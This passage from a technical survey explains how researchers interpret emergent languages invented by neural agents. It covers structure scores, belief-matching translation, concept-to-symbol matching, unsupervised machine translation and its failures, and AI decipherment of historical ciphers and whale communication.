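Other methods also use the record of what each message described. In *Morpheme Induction for Emergent Language*, Boldt and Mortensen (2025) look for morphemes, the smallest meaningful pieces of a language, such as "play" and "-ed" in "played". Their algorithm considers every run of symbols and every combination of listed attributes, and picks the pair with the highest mutual information. It then deletes that pair from the records and repeats the process on what is left. Suppose an agent sends "s"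 for a square, "st" for a square with a cross in it, and "ct" for a circle with a cross in it. The algorithm can match "t" with the cross and remove both, which leaves "s" paired with the square and "c" with the circle.

On artificial codes with known morphemes, this algorithm did much better than methods borrowed from machine translation. On photograph captions, it matched "bike" and "bicycle" with bicycles, but further down its list it also matched "bride" with a dining table and a tie. In one language invented for a game with pictures of coloured shapes, it matched symbol 32 with circles and symbol 7 sent twice with "not blue".

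In a game with four attributes of four values each, sixteen values in all, the algorithm found 223 morphemes, averaging about three symbols each. In the invented languages, meanings had several forms more often than forms had several meanings. Boldt and Mortensen explain that the reward penalises ambiguity, because it makes the receiver choose wrongly, but does not penalise having ten ways to say "red".

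Nobody knows the true morphemes of an invented language, so researchers cannot check these results directly. The algorithm also depends on a list of attributes that the researcher provides. If the list contains only colours and shapes, none of them will match the second character of the parity code, however many messages there are. This step is already a kind of translation, because it uses the researcher's list to interpret the messages.

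### Scores for structure

Researchers most often measure structure with topographic similarity, which tests whether similar objects get similar messages. For every pair of objects, they count the attributes that differ and the edits (insertions, deletions or replacements of one character) needed to turn one object's message into the other's. The score is the rank correlation between the two sets of counts. It ranges from −1 to 1 and is about 0 when the counts are unrelated.

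The four coloured shapes make six pairs:

| Pair | Attributes that differ | Edits, compositional code | Edits, parity code |
|---|---|---|---|
| red circle, red square | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| red circle, blue circle | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| red circle, blue square | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| red square, blue circle | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| red square, blue square | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| blue circle, blue square | 1 | 1 | 1 |

For the compositional code, the edits equal the differences in every row, so the score is 1. For the parity code, each column averages 4/3. The products of the two deviations from that average in each row add up to −2/3, and the squared deviations in either column add up to 4/3, so the correlation is (−2/3) ÷ (4/3) = −0.5. Ranking the distances first makes no difference here, because each column contains only two different values. Both codes still carry 2 bits and earn the full reward.

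If we swap 0 and 1 in the second position of the compositional code, so that 0 means "square" and 1 means "circle", every message describes a different object. The distances between objects' messages stay the same, so the score is still 1. All eight compositional codes score 1, and all sixteen codes with a parity character score −0.5. The score therefore separates the two kinds of structure but doesn't show what each symbol refers to.

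Like partial credit in the reconstruction game, the score depends on which attributes the researcher chooses. If the attributes were colour and parity, each code would get the other's score. *Automated Semantic Rules Detection (ASRD) for Emergent Communication Interpretation* (2026) takes a high score to mean that a language is based on the attributes of the image. A low score does not show the opposite, since the parity code scores low even though it is based entirely on colour and shape.

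Even a perfectly regular code may score below 1 if its words are longer than one character. Gilberti and colleagues built codes that gave each attribute value a fixed string and joined the strings in a fixed order, and these scored only about 0.63. Their codes that used one string for a combination of attributes, as the Spanish ending "-amos" expresses first person, plural and present tense at once, scored 0.24. *Communication between Frozen Large Language Models via Prompt Optimization* (2026) corrects for the lower ceiling by dividing each invented code's score by what a perfect code would score on the same objects.

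Chaabouni and colleagues introduced two scores that look for particular kinds of structure. Positional disentanglement measures whether each position in a message tracks a single attribute. For each position, it takes the mutual information with the attribute that the position tracks best, subtracts the mutual information with the runner-up, and divides by the position's entropy. The score is the average over all positions:

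posdis = (1/L) Σⱼ [ I(sⱼ; a₁) − I(sⱼ; a₂) ] / H(sⱼ)

Here L is the length of the message, sⱼ is the symbol in position j, and a₁ and a₂ are the best and second-best attributes for that position. In the compositional code, each character carries 1 bit about its own attribute and nothing about the other, so the score is 1. In the parity code, the first character scores 1 and the second scores 0, because parity alone reveals neither the colour nor the shape. The code's score is the average, 0.5.

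Bag-of-symbols disentanglement ignores order and considers only how often each symbol occurs in a message. It suits a language like English when it joins nouns, where "cats and dogs" means the same as "dogs and cats". It gives odd results for the four objects:

| Code | Topographic similarity | Positional | Bag of symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| compositional | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| compositional, 0 and 1 swapped in second position | 1 | 1 | 0 |
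| compositional, with r/b for colour and c/s for shape | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| parity | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.33 |

In the compositional code, a message with one 0 and one 1 could describe a red square or a blue circle, so the counts reveal neither colour nor shape. In the parity code, such a message always describes a square, so the counts reveal the shape. The parity code therefore scores better, unless the compositional code uses different letters for its two positions. Among the languages that Chaabouni and colleagues' agents invented, topographic similarity and positional disentanglement had a correlation of only 0.08, so an interpreter can infer little about one score from the other.

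They disagree partly because "compositional" can mean several things. Linguists usually call a language compositional if the meaning of an expression depends only on its parts and the rules for combining them. Kharitonov and Baroni object that even very opaque codes meet this definition. The parity code meets it because it has a rule for combining characters, which is that matching characters mean a circle. Most researchers have a narrower property in mind, that each symbol can be read without looking at the others. Kharitonov and Baroni call this naïve compositionality.

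### Structure and new objects

Many researchers hoped that these scores would also show whether agents could describe new combinations of attributes. Chaabouni and colleagues tested this in 141 versions of their game. Only four versions showed a significant correlation between any of the scores and accuracy on new combinations. In one version, topographic similarity among the most accurate codes ranged from 0.11 to 0.64.

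The relation was stronger in the other direction. Of the languages with positional disentanglement above 0.5, 90 per cent had an accuracy of more than 80 per cent on new combinations. Of those with topographic similarity above 0.5, only 11 per cent did. A high positional score was thus a fairly good sign that a language would extend to new objects, but a low score was little help in predicting whether it would.

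Later work has questioned how far the scores diverge from structure. *Defending Compositionality in Emergent Languages* (Auersperger, 2022) reports that compositionality seems essential for success on new combinations if the test data are suitable. *Information Structure in Mappings* (2025) argues that invented languages are compositional but full of variation, which hides their structure from the usual scores. Human languages vary too, with synonyms and flexible word order, and people still understand new sentences. In that paper's experiments, regularity correlated closely with success on new combinations early in training, but once a language was regular enough to handle them reliably, extra regularity made no difference. This may explain much of the earlier result, because Chaabouni and colleagues measured only pairs that had already mastered their training objects.

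Boldt and Mortensen's analysis of morphemes supports the same conclusion, though it covered only five invented languages. Most morphemes stood for one or two attributes, which suggests some compositional structure, but the languages' topographic similarities ranged from 0.04 to 0.39, with no obvious link to the size of the meanings.

Structure had a clearer benefit for newcomers. Chaabouni and colleagues froze trained senders and gave each a new receiver that had to learn the code from scratch. The more compositional the code, the faster the receiver learned it, with correlations of up to 0.87. This also held for smaller receivers and receivers of a different design, although the correlation for the different design was only about 0.35. An interpreter is also a newcomer and would probably find such codes easier to learn. But after each message, training corrected the new receiver using the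 object the sender had seen, so it learned the code from messages paired with their objects.

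## Can a shared situation stand in for the missing text?

People can gather the same kind of record that Chaabouni and colleagues' new receivers learned from. An experimenter can put an agent in any situation the game allows, note its message, and ask people what they would say there. But the person and the agent may not mean the same thing, as in the example of the two cars. To get round this problem, Andreas and colleagues propose in *Translating Neuralese* that two messages mean the same if they would give a listener the same belief about the speaker's situation.

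### Comparing beliefs

A driver who hears "I'm going north" from a car hidden in fog can rule out some of the places it might be heading for. An agent's message, here a vector of 64 numbers, narrows down the possibilities in the same way for anyone who knows when the agent sends it. A list of probabilities, one for each situation the speaker might be in, can therefore represent the meaning of either message. If z is the message, s is the speaker's situation and c is what the listener can see, Bayes' rule gives these probabilities:

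b(s | z, c) = p(z | s) p(s, c) / Σ p(z | s′) p(s′, c)

Here p(z | s) is how often a speaker in situation s sends z, p(s, c) is how often s and c occur together, and the sum runs over every situation the speaker might be in. For example, if the four coloured shapes are equally common, a listener who hears "circle" assigns probability ½ to the red circle and ½ to the blue one. The formula describes what a perfect reasoner who knew the speaker's habits would conclude, but real listeners need not calculate it.

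To compare the beliefs from two messages, z and z′, Andreas and colleagues use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL = Σ b(s | z, c) ln [ b(s | z, c) / b(s | z′, c) ]

The divergence is zero when the beliefs are identical and grows as they differ more. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits.

Andreas and colleagues give an example with two small languages. One has a name for each of three shapes, while the other has only two words, "few" and "many", for the number of sides. Let the shapes be a large triangle, a small pentagon and a large hexagon, in that order, and suppose that an agent's message usually means the hexagon, so that it gives the beliefs (0.1, 0.1, 0.8). "Many" gives (0.05, 0.45, 0.5) and "few" gives (0.9, 0.05, 0.05). The divergences are:

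- "many": 0.1 ln(0.1/0.05) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.45) + 0.8 ln(0.8/0.5) ≈ 0.29 nats
- "few": 0.1 ln(0.1/0.9) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.05) + 0.8 ln(0.8/0.05) ≈ 2.07 nats

"Many" is the better translation. "Few" scores badly because it makes the hexagon sixteen times less likely than the agent's message does. The measure penalizes vague translations less. "Not sure", which gives each shape a probability of one third, would score 0.46, much better than "few".

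A message can occur in many contexts, so the full translation score is an average:

q(z, z′) = Σ p(s, c | z, z′) × KL

The weights are higher for contexts in which both messages are likely. The translator calculates q for each human phrase on a list and chooses the phrase with the lowest q.

Nobody can add up every possible photograph or drive, so Andreas and colleagues estimate the score from samples. They draw a speaker's situation and a listener's context at random, then draw other situations that the speaker might have been in, given the same context. For each of these situations, a second network trained to imitate the agent estimates how likely the agent is to send its message, and a network fitted to records of what people said estimates how likely a person is to use the candidate phrase. They rescale each set of probabilities to add up to 1, which gives two beliefs, and average the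 divergence between these beliefs over many draws.

*Analogs of Linguistic Structure in Deep Representations* (2017), a follow-up, also compares a network's vector messages with human phrases, but it compares their truth conditions, meaning which objects in a scene each is true of.

### True beliefs and right actions

A translator could instead look for the phrase that makes the listener act correctly, which can lead to the opposite choice. In the shapes example, Andreas and colleagues suppose that the listener must pull a lever marked "large" or "small" to match the target's size. When the target is the hexagon, "many" leaves the listener unsure whether it is small or large. "Few" makes the listener think of the triangle, which is the wrong shape but also large, so the listener pulls the correct lever. With the numbers above, the listener is 95 per cent sure that the target is large after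 hearing "few", but only 55 per cent sure after hearing "many". A translator concerned only with the lever would therefore choose "few" and mislead the listener about the shape. Andreas and colleagues chose to match beliefs because they wanted people to understand the agents as well as cooperate with them.

They also proved a limit on how much reward a listener can lose through this choice. Their proof covers games with one message, one action and a reward between 0 and 1, and a listener who always takes the best action given its beliefs. If a translation scores D or less, this listener's average reward is at most √(2D) lower than that of a listener who knows the speaker's language.

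The proof uses δ, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two beliefs give to any event. Pinsker's inequality implies that δ is at most √(D/2). Since rewards run from 0 to 1, a listener with the translated belief misjudges the average reward of any action by at most δ. It may overrate the action it takes by up to δ and underrate the best action by up to δ, so it loses at most 2δ, which is no more than √(2D).

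For "many", the limit is √(2 × 0.29), or about 0.77 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the loss could still be large. Once D reaches 0.5, the limit is 1, and the theorem doesn't rule out the listener losing everything. Guaranteeing a loss of no more than 0.1 would require D to be 0.005 or less.

In this example, the listener loses no reward on "many". It is 55 per cent sure that the target is large, so it pulls the "large" lever, just as a listener who understood the original would. But if "many" had given (0.05, 0.55, 0.4), the listener would have pulled "small", and the average reward would have fallen from 0.9 to 0.1, although D would have risen only to 0.45. A small error in belief can leave the reward unchanged or reduce it sharply, depending on how close the listener is to changing its action. A guarantee that covers every game has to allow for the sharp reduction.

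Andreas and colleagues prove a second result, about people who play the same game in different ways. Suppose 95 drivers in 100 report their position and the other five announce only when they enter and leave the junction. If the agent does what the five do, a translator that looks for the most common human message in the same situation will choose a position report. A translator that matches beliefs will choose the five drivers' phrases, however rare they are, provided that those phrases match the agent's messages exactly and the two groups use different phrases.

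### Colours, birds and cars

Andreas and colleagues tested their method on two referential games and the driving game. In the referential games, the speaker had to identify one of two colours or one of two photographs of birds. The human words for the colours came from an existing collection of colour names, and those for the birds were the 50 most common two-word phrases in a set of written descriptions. For the driving game, the researchers paid pairs of people to play 382 games, using messages of one to three words.

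In each test, a listener received a translated message and had to decide which of two situations the speaker had been in. The researchers compared their method with a random choice of phrase and with a more conventional method, which pairs each message with the phrase that speakers of the other language are most likely to use in the same situations. The table, from Andreas and colleagues, gives the percentage of correct guesses:

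| Game and direction | Random phrase | Same situation | Same belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colours, agent to English | 50 | 72 | 86 |
| Colours, English to agent | 50 | 70 | 73 |
| Birds, agent to English | 50 | 57 | 75 |
| Birds, English to agent | 50 | 55 | 60 |
| Driving, agent to English | 50 | 45 | 57 |
| Driving, English to agent | 50 | 45 | 61 |

Without translation, agents understood each other 100 per cent of the time for colours, 95 per cent for birds and 85 per cent for driving. The figures for English were 83, 77 and 77 per cent. Of the translation methods, matching beliefs did best in all six comparisons, and its lead was largest when translating bird messages into English. In the driving game, where speakers have the most choice about what to mention, matching beliefs did only a little better than chance, and pairing by situation did worse than chance.

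The listener for English was a simple statistical model, not a person. Andreas and colleagues fitted it to the human data, and it ignored word order. They report that it matched real people's judgements 83 per cent of the time for colours and 77 per cent for birds and driving. These scores are the same as its scores on untranslated English, so "judgements" may refer to the situations that human speakers were describing, not to guesses by human listeners. Either way, the experiment shows that a model of English usage can extract information from the translated messages. It is weaker evidence that a person reading them would understand the agent.

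Translated colour messages did slightly better than English, at 86 per cent against 83. Andreas and colleagues suggest that the agents had found a better strategy than the people in the data. The comparison also favours the agents, because they saw both colours and learned to tell them apart, while the colour names came from people who were not playing the game.

For one colour message, the five best candidate translations were "olive", "puke", "pea", "grey" and "brown", which mostly describe one region of colour. For one bird message, they included "large bird", "black wings" and "black crown". These phrases suggest that the agents were using coarse features such as size and colour, although they are not synonyms, since a small bird can have black wings.

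The researchers also tested whether translation helped an agent to drive. They replayed a recorded person's moves and translated that person's messages for the agent, which had to avoid a collision. Average reward was 1.54 with matched beliefs, 1.49 with pairing by situation and 1.35 with random phrases, compared with 1.93 for two agents that shared a code. The share of completed drives hardly changed, at 67, 67 and 64 per cent. Since nearly two thirds of drives succeeded with random translations, completing a drive is weak evidence that the agent understood the messages. The recorded person could not respond to the agent, so the test covered only translation from English.

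### Matching symbols to labels

A researcher who already has labels for the things in a game can look for the symbol that goes with each label. Lazaridou and colleagues did this with their 20 human categories. But a code with a different symbol for every object would get a purity score of 100 per cent, because each group would contain only one thing, so they compared each score with the score after shuffling the symbols among the objects. This chance level was 19 per cent for the best code from the plain game and 33 per cent for the agents that also learned ordinary labels, less than half the actual score in each case.

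*Emergence of Communication in an Interactive World with Consistent Speakers* (2018) uses a stricter measure of how well symbols match concepts. For each concept, such as "red", it finds the symbol that most reliably indicates that concept. It then multiplies how often the concept is present when the symbol is used by how often the symbol is used when the concept is present. The average across concepts is high only if each concept has its own symbol.

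Carmeli, Belinkov and Meir (2024), in *Concept-Best-Matching*, turned this idea into a method that also produces a dictionary. Their sender sees a set of objects, some of which are targets because they fit a rule such as "red triangle", and the receiver must pick out all the targets. They count how often each invented word appears in messages about each concept. An algorithm then pairs words with concepts, using each word and each concept at most once, to make the total count for the pairs as large as possible. To get a score, they take the number of words or concepts in each example, whichever is larger, add these numbers up, and divide the total count by the sum. A score of 1 means that every word matches exactly one concept.

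For the four coloured shapes, a code with r and b for colour and c and s for shape makes four pairs that each occur twice. The total is 8 out of a possible 8, so the score is 1. A second code keeps r and b but replaces the shape letters with letters for parity, so that m marks the red circle and the blue square, and n marks the other two. The letters r and b still match their colours twice each, but m and n each occur once with "circle" and once with "square". The best total is therefore 6, and the score is 0.75. The algorithm must still pair m and n with something, so the dictionary will include an entry such as "m = circle", which is wrong half the time and scores the same as "m = square".

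The codes that Carmeli and colleagues studied were far from one word per concept. The best score for matching words to concepts was 0.73, from agents that identified targets with 92 per cent accuracy when each rule named a single concept. Topographic similarity, the standard score, was only 0.07 for that code, so it would have missed most of the match. With rules of up to four concepts, the matching scores ranged from 0.23 to 0.55. In one simple game, the sender used 11 words for 17 concepts, and the algorithm could match 10 of them.

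The method sorts these failures into types. An ambiguous word covers several concepts, a paraphrase is a word with no concept left to match, and an unmatched concept has no word. These types are more useful to an interpreter than a single number, but the method still scores every code by how close it comes to one word per concept. Human languages would fall short because they have synonyms, and the entangled codes that Chaabouni and colleagues found would too, even though their users could describe new objects.

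Later methods relax this requirement. The algorithm by Boldt and Mortensen allows several forms for one meaning and can match one form with a group of concepts. In photograph captions, it matched "skier" with a person and skis together. On artificial codes, it had the most trouble with small samples, overlapping forms and forms with several meanings. Invented languages are likely to contain the last two.

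*Automated Semantic Rules Detection (ASRD) for Emergent Communication Interpretation* looks for patterns instead of counting pairs. It collects all the messages about images that share a property, finds the positions where these messages all have the same symbol, and discards positions that never change across the full set of messages. In one test, the images showed two shapes, such as a filled circle and a cross, in some spatial relation. Seven of the ten message positions never changed. The other three carried some information about the shapes but none about the spatial relation. These patterns help to explain why the receivers were right only 24 per cent of the time.

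The same method gave a less useful result for photographs of people, animals and round objects. The agents succeeded about 95 per cent of the time, but in one sender's code each rule linked a whole sequence of symbols to a single value, such as skateboarding. An interpreter can look up these rules but cannot use them to work out an unrecorded message.

### Translating through pictures

Pictures can connect two human languages even when nobody has translated between them. In *Emergent Translation in Multi-Agent Communication*, Lee, Cho and colleagues (2017) trained pairs of agents. Each agent had pictures captioned in one language, and no picture had captions in both. For example, one agent described a picture in English, and the other, which produced only Japanese, had to choose that picture from two. The agents also swapped roles.

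To win, the Japanese agent had to turn an English sentence into a vector close to the one it computed for the right picture. It already had a component that turned picture vectors into Japanese captions, so the researchers could translate an English sentence by having the agent caption the sentence's vector as if it came from a picture.

They scored the translations with BLEU, which measures overlap with human versions on a scale from 0 to 100. Their best model scored 35.3 from English to Japanese, against 38.6 for an ordinary system trained on paired captions. From German to English, the scores were 19.8 and 21.4. The gap was much larger, at 7.4 against 16.7 from German to English, for captions that professional translators had translated from English into German. The researchers had less training text for that test, and the ordinary system had learned from true parallel data.

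A test by Lee and colleagues shows what the shared pictures contribute. They gave each agent two separate networks for processing pictures, one for speaking and one for understanding. The agents played just as well, but their translations became much worse because the vectors for foreign sentences no longer lined up with those the captioning component could use. Translation therefore depended on a link between the two languages that the game did not require.

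Gaps and errors in the pictures carry over into what the agents learn. Most of the pictures for the English word "fox" showed a person, while those for the German "Fuchs" showed the animal, so the German agent placed "fox" near "celebrity" and "girl", and the English agent placed "Fuchs" near the German words for kangaroo and lion. Translations of news text were worse. A German sentence about people swimming in the Dead Sea all year round came out as "a man is surfing in the ocean". Most of the words were missing from the training captions, and a photograph cannot show "all year round".

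In *Linking Emergent and Natural Languages via Corpus Transfer*, Yao, Yu and colleagues (2022) connected an invented language to human ones in two ways, only one of which involves translation. For the other, they trained agents on a referential game with 2.8 million photographs and collected the sender's messages. They then trained a language model on 2 million symbols from these messages before training it on a small amount of a human language. Across ten languages, this lowered the model's perplexity, a measure of its uncertainty about the next word, by an average of 24.6 per cent compared with training on the human language alone.

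We can learn little from this result about what the messages mean. Text made only of matched brackets also helped, although brackets refer to nothing. Shuffling the symbols within each message removed only part of the benefit. The model probably learned general patterns from the invented text, such as the tendency of certain symbols to recur. Increasing the invented text from 2 million to 30 million symbols lowered perplexity by only another 2.4 per cent, compared with 23.8 per cent for Spanish.

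In a second test, which bore more directly on meaning, Yao and colleagues first trained a model to produce the sender's messages for photographs, then trained it on 5,000 human captions. The first step raised its BLEU score from 14.1 to 15.3, while training on English captions first raised it to 18.5. The model must therefore have learned from the messages to pick out some features of photographs that people also mention.

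The researchers also wanted a quick way to predict which invented languages would help most, so they trained an ordinary translation model on the sender's messages and human captions for 50,000 photographs. The model's translation quality had a correlation of 0.83 with how much a language would help with Hebrew, while topographic similarity had a correlation of 0.003.

### Parallel data in all but name?

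Yao and colleagues treated messages and captions of the same photographs as translations of each other. Boldt and Mortensen also describe their input, messages and the attributes they go with, as parallel data. Andreas and colleagues say they have no parallel data, but their comparison method, which pairs messages by situation, needed only the agent and a set of situations that people had already described. It is fair to object that the researchers did have a parallel text, which they had written themselves.

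Whether a shared situation can stand in for the missing text depends on what counts as parallel data. The scribes of the Rosetta Stone meant to say the same thing in each script. Two people who describe the same photograph have no such agreement, and one may mention the weather while the other mentions the colour of a car. In the colour game, treating such pairs as translations gave 72 per cent and comparing beliefs gave 86 per cent, so the distinction matters in practice. Both methods still need the same record of who said what in which situation, but comparing beliefs makes better use of it.

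This record takes work to collect. People had to play the driving game before anyone could translate the agents' messages, and for a task that no person can perform, there would be no human messages to compare. The researchers must also describe each situation in a form that covers everything a message might be about. For the driving game, Andreas and colleagues used the car's position, direction and goal, and the map. The agents also had a memory of earlier steps, which was not available to the translation model. If an agent sent a message about an event three moves earlier, the model would average over all the histories that could have led to the present position, losing much of the meaning.

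A shared situation also cannot distinguish between readings that are always true together. If every object is a red circle or a blue square, "red" and "circle" produce the same belief and get the same score. The same is true of Quine's "rabbit" and "undetached rabbit part" in every possible sample, so the method of Andreas and colleagues treats them as having the same meaning.

### Meanings that are not on the list

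All these methods, except those that generate captions, choose a meaning from a list that people have supplied. If the right meaning is not on the list, the method returns the nearest one that is.

The parity code shows how far off this can be. A 0 as its second character gives a belief of ½ in the red circle and ½ in the blue square. Suppose the human list contains "red", "blue", "circle", "square" and "not sure", and that each of the first four gives a belief of 0.45 in each of the two objects it fits and 0.05 in each of the other two. "Circle", like the other three words, scores ½ ln(0.5/0.45) + ½ ln(0.5/0.05), or about 1.20 nats. "Not sure", which leaves all four objects at ¼, scores ln 2, or about 0.69. The translator would therefore choose "not sure" for a character that always carries exact information.

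An interpreter who checks the score will see that the translation has lost everything, because a loss of 0.69 nats is 1 bit, which is all the information in the character. Translating whole messages avoids the problem, since 11 and "blue circle" both identify the blue circle with complete certainty. The interpreter would then have a correct dictionary of four messages without knowing how the code works. That is enough for four objects, but not for a code with more messages than anyone can look up.

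Another remedy is to lengthen the list. *Automated Semantic Rules Detection* does this with hyperattributes, properties that the researchers define from simpler ones, such as "both shapes are filled". In the test with two shapes, one pattern meant that one shape was a filled square and the other a filled circle, without indicating which was which. No single value of either shape would have matched it. A researcher could add "colour and shape match" in the same way and find the parity character at once.

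But someone has to think of the property first. Four objects can be divided into two groups in seven ways, few enough to try them all. The 64 objects in Task & Talk can be divided in about nine quintillion ways, and for photographs there is no complete list of objects to divide.

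## Can a language be translated from its patterns alone?

An interpreter may have a log of the agents' messages but no record of what the agents saw when they sent them. The interpreter could still compare the log with a large amount of English text about similar things. Since about 2018, engineers have built systems that translate between human languages this way, using a separate body of text in each language and no indication of which sentences correspond. This is called unsupervised machine translation because the system has no correct translations to learn from.

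The simplest pattern to compare is how often each word occurs. Suppose three symbols make up 50, 30 and 20 per cent of a code, and "red", "blue" and "green" make up 50, 30 and 20 per cent of an English text about the same things. Only one of the six ways to pair the symbols with the words matches their frequencies. If the shares are 40, 40 and 20 per cent on both sides, two pairings fit. An interpreter could then swap the two common words in every translation and be unable to detect the mistake by counting words.

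The method also assumes that each thing comes up equally often in both texts. If the agents saw mostly blue objects and the English text was mostly about red ones, there might again be exactly one perfect pairing, and it would be wrong.

When two symbols are equally common, their neighbours can show which word each one matches. If the first often occurs next to the rare symbol and the second never does, and "red" often occurs next to the rare word and "green" never does, then the first symbol matches "red". But some codes are too regular for this to help. If the four coloured shapes are equally common, each colour occurs equally often with each shape, both in the compositional code and in English, so swapping "red" with "blue", or "circle" with "square", leaves every count unchanged.

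### From two texts to a translator

*When Does Unsupervised Machine Translation Work?* (Marchisio, Duh and Koehn, 2020) describes a typical system, which first learns a vector for each word, separately for each language. Words that occur in similar contexts get similar vectors, so "cat" ends up near "dog". English and Spanish vectors can't be compared directly because they come from separate training runs, but the pattern of distances between words may be much the same in both languages.

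To find its first word pairs, the system lists each word's similarities to all the other words in its own language, from highest to lowest. Suppose the similarity is 0.8 for cat and dog, 0.3 for cat and car, and 0.1 for dog and car. The list for "cat" is then (0.8, 0.3), for "dog" (0.8, 0.1) and for "car" (0.3, 0.1). If a Spanish word has the list (0.8, 0.3), the system pairs it with "cat". If "cat" and "dog" both had a similarity of 0.2 to "car", their lists would be identical, and the system could confuse them.

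The system then rotates the two sets of vectors to bring the paired words as close together as possible. It builds a better dictionary from the words that are now nearest to each other, and repeats the process.

A dictionary alone gives word-by-word translations, so the system needs two more kinds of training to produce sentences. In denoising, it receives a sentence with words missing or out of order and restores the original, which teaches it the normal word order of each language. In back-translation, it turns an English sentence into rough French, then trains on turning that French back into the original English. It does the same starting from French. As translation in each direction improves, it produces better training data for the other.

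Back-translation trains a system to translate a sentence into another language and back, and rewards it for recovering the original, even if the sentence in between has the wrong meaning. Kim, Graça and Ney (2020), in *When and Why is Unsupervised Neural Machine Translation Useless?*, point out that any one-to-one mapping of sentences would satisfy this test. They tried it with two toy languages, one written in lower-case letters and the other in capitals. A system could get a perfect score by converting each letter, as intended, or by copying it unchanged. All ten runs learned to convert when "a" and "A" started with the same vector, but only two of ten did when the starting vectors were unrelated. Every run reconstructed the original letters perfectly, so the training score did not distinguish the runs that had learned to translate from those that had not.

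A real system made a similar mistake when it translated a German headline about four maps of Munich as "Eight things". Kim and colleagues explain that "four" and "eight" occur in the same contexts, so the system could not tell which one *vier* meant, as with the two equally common symbols.

### Where the method fails

Unsupervised translation works well under good conditions. Marchisio and colleagues trained a system on United Nations documents in French and English without indicating which sentences were translations of each other. It scored 27.6 on BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations, while an ordinary system trained on the paired sentences scored 29.9.

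Søgaard, Ruder and Vulić (2018), in *On the Limitations of Unsupervised Bilingual Dictionary Induction*, tested the first step, the alignment of word vectors, on a wider range of languages. In the version they studied, a second network tries to distinguish converted English vectors from real foreign ones, and training adjusts the conversion until it can't. They compared this with a method that starts from words spelled identically in both languages. The table gives the percentage of English words for which each method found a correct translation:

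| From English to | Patterns alone | Starting from identical words |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 81.9 | 82.6 |
| Polish | 46.8 | 52.6 |
| Hungarian | 45.1 | 46.6 |
| Turkish | 32.7 | 39.2 |
| Finnish | 0.1 | 28.0 |
| Greek | 0.1 | 43.0 |
| Estonian | 0.0 | 31.5 |

The score for Finnish stayed at zero even when the text was increased to 1.7 billion words. Søgaard and colleagues suspect that grammar is part of the problem, because Finnish and Estonian words take many different endings. Between those two related languages, the method found 29.6 per cent of translations. The identical words, many of them names, give only weak guidance, but they were enough to make the method work for all three pairs that had failed.

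The method also failed for English and Spanish when the two texts came from different fields, such as parliamentary debates and medicine. It failed again when the vectors came from two different algorithms. The patterns the method relies on therefore come from the subject matter and the algorithms as well as the languages.

Marchisio and colleagues found the same with whole sentences. Their French–English system scored 27.0 when both texts came from different parts of the United Nations collection, and 3.9 when the English came from general web pages. Results with mismatched texts also varied by chance. In five of ten runs, almost none of the dictionary entries were right, while in the other five more than 15 per cent were. One of the more accurate runs went on to score 17.4. For Sinhala and Nepali, which have little good text online, the scores were 0.2 and 0.4.

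The mismatch between the two sets of text can be subtle. Kim and colleagues scored 15.1 on English-to-Chinese translation with 1.7 million sentences of web news in each language, mostly from the same years. The score was only 1.9 when they used 28.6 million sentences but took the Chinese news from earlier years and traditional agencies. They also found that 50,000 pairs of translated sentences, combined with ordinary text, gave better results than 100 million unpaired German and English sentences.

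Later systems start from models already trained on text in many languages, and Marchisio and colleagues credit one of these with the first good results for Sinhala and Nepali. In *Ensemble Self-Training for Unsupervised Machine Translation*, Aharon, Shaki and Kraus (2026) combined several systems that had each learned a different additional language. This raised scores by an average of 1.7 points for translation from English and 0.67 for translation into English, on a measure that compares short runs of characters.

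### Ciphers and lost scripts

Patterns are much more useful when the interpreter knows the underlying language. A simple cipher that replaces each letter with another symbol has 26! possible keys, or about 4 × 10²⁶, so specifying one takes only about 88 bits. Even a page of text contains far more information than that, and almost every wrong key turns it into gibberish.

AI models solved dozens of historical ciphers in the autumn of 2026. The Straits Times' *‘Mixed feelings’: AI cracks centuries-old ciphers* (2026) reports that an engineer named Carter Church used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to read a coded 1809 letter to one of Napoleon's generals. The letter's two dozen lines of symbols, numbers and letters give the positions of French and allied troops. The model took six hours. According to The News International's *AI decodes Napoleon's cipher after 217 years in 6 hours* (2026), Church gave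 it a single blurry reproduction from a 1969 army journal, so it also had to transcribe the marks.

Church needed to learn very little about codebreaking or the period, but the model's training data included a lot of French and military history. Satoshi Tomokiyo, who keeps an online list of unsolved ciphers, told the news agency AFP that AI had cracked most of them since mid-September. He expects some of the rest to stay unsolved for years because there is less relevant data.

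The solution to a short cipher can be doubtful even when the language is known. In September, Schneier (2026) reported in *Claude Fable Solves a Historical Cipher* that an Anthropic model had solved a 370-year-old cipher in 44 minutes. A reader replied with a link to a claimed refutation. The cipher is only two lines long, so there is little text for testing one solution against another.

With a lost script, the interpreter may not know the language either. *Neural Decipherment via Minimum-Cost Flow* (Luo, Cao and Barzilay, 2019) describes a program that looks for cognates, which are words in two languages that descend from the same older word. It learns which characters tend to correspond, using what linguists know about how languages change. The program improved on earlier automatic results for Ugaritic, a language of Bronze Age Syria related to Hebrew. It translated 67.3 per cent of the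 Linear B cognates correctly, the first automatic result for that script, but it relied on Ventris's earlier identification of Greek as the related language. The method needs cognates, and an invented code has none in any human language.

### The theory of translating whales

Whale communication has no cognates with human languages either. In *A Theory of Unsupervised Translation Motivated by Understanding Animal Communication* (2022), Goldwasser, Kalai and two colleagues asked what it would take to translate such a language. All four belong to Project CETI, which studies how sperm whales communicate. They define the correct translation as the one a mermaid fluent in English and whale would give. If the whales said things about their sonar sense that English has no words for, she might have to write "(something about echolocation)".

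The theory does not assume that whales talk about the same things as people. It assumes instead that the translator has a prior, which is a measure of how plausible any English text would be as a translation from whale. A language model could provide one. The GPT-3 model rated "The calf nursed from its mother" over 1,000 times as likely as the same sentence with "father". A learner collects whale recordings, tries every translator in some fixed family, and keeps the one whose translations are the most plausible overall. If ρ(y) is the plausibility of a text y, the learner minimises this sum over the recordings x:

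Σ log [ 1 / ρ(f(x)) ]

Here f is the translator. The theory also assumes that the correct translator belongs to the family, that no two recordings have the same translation, and that the prior gives every correct translation a nonzero probability.

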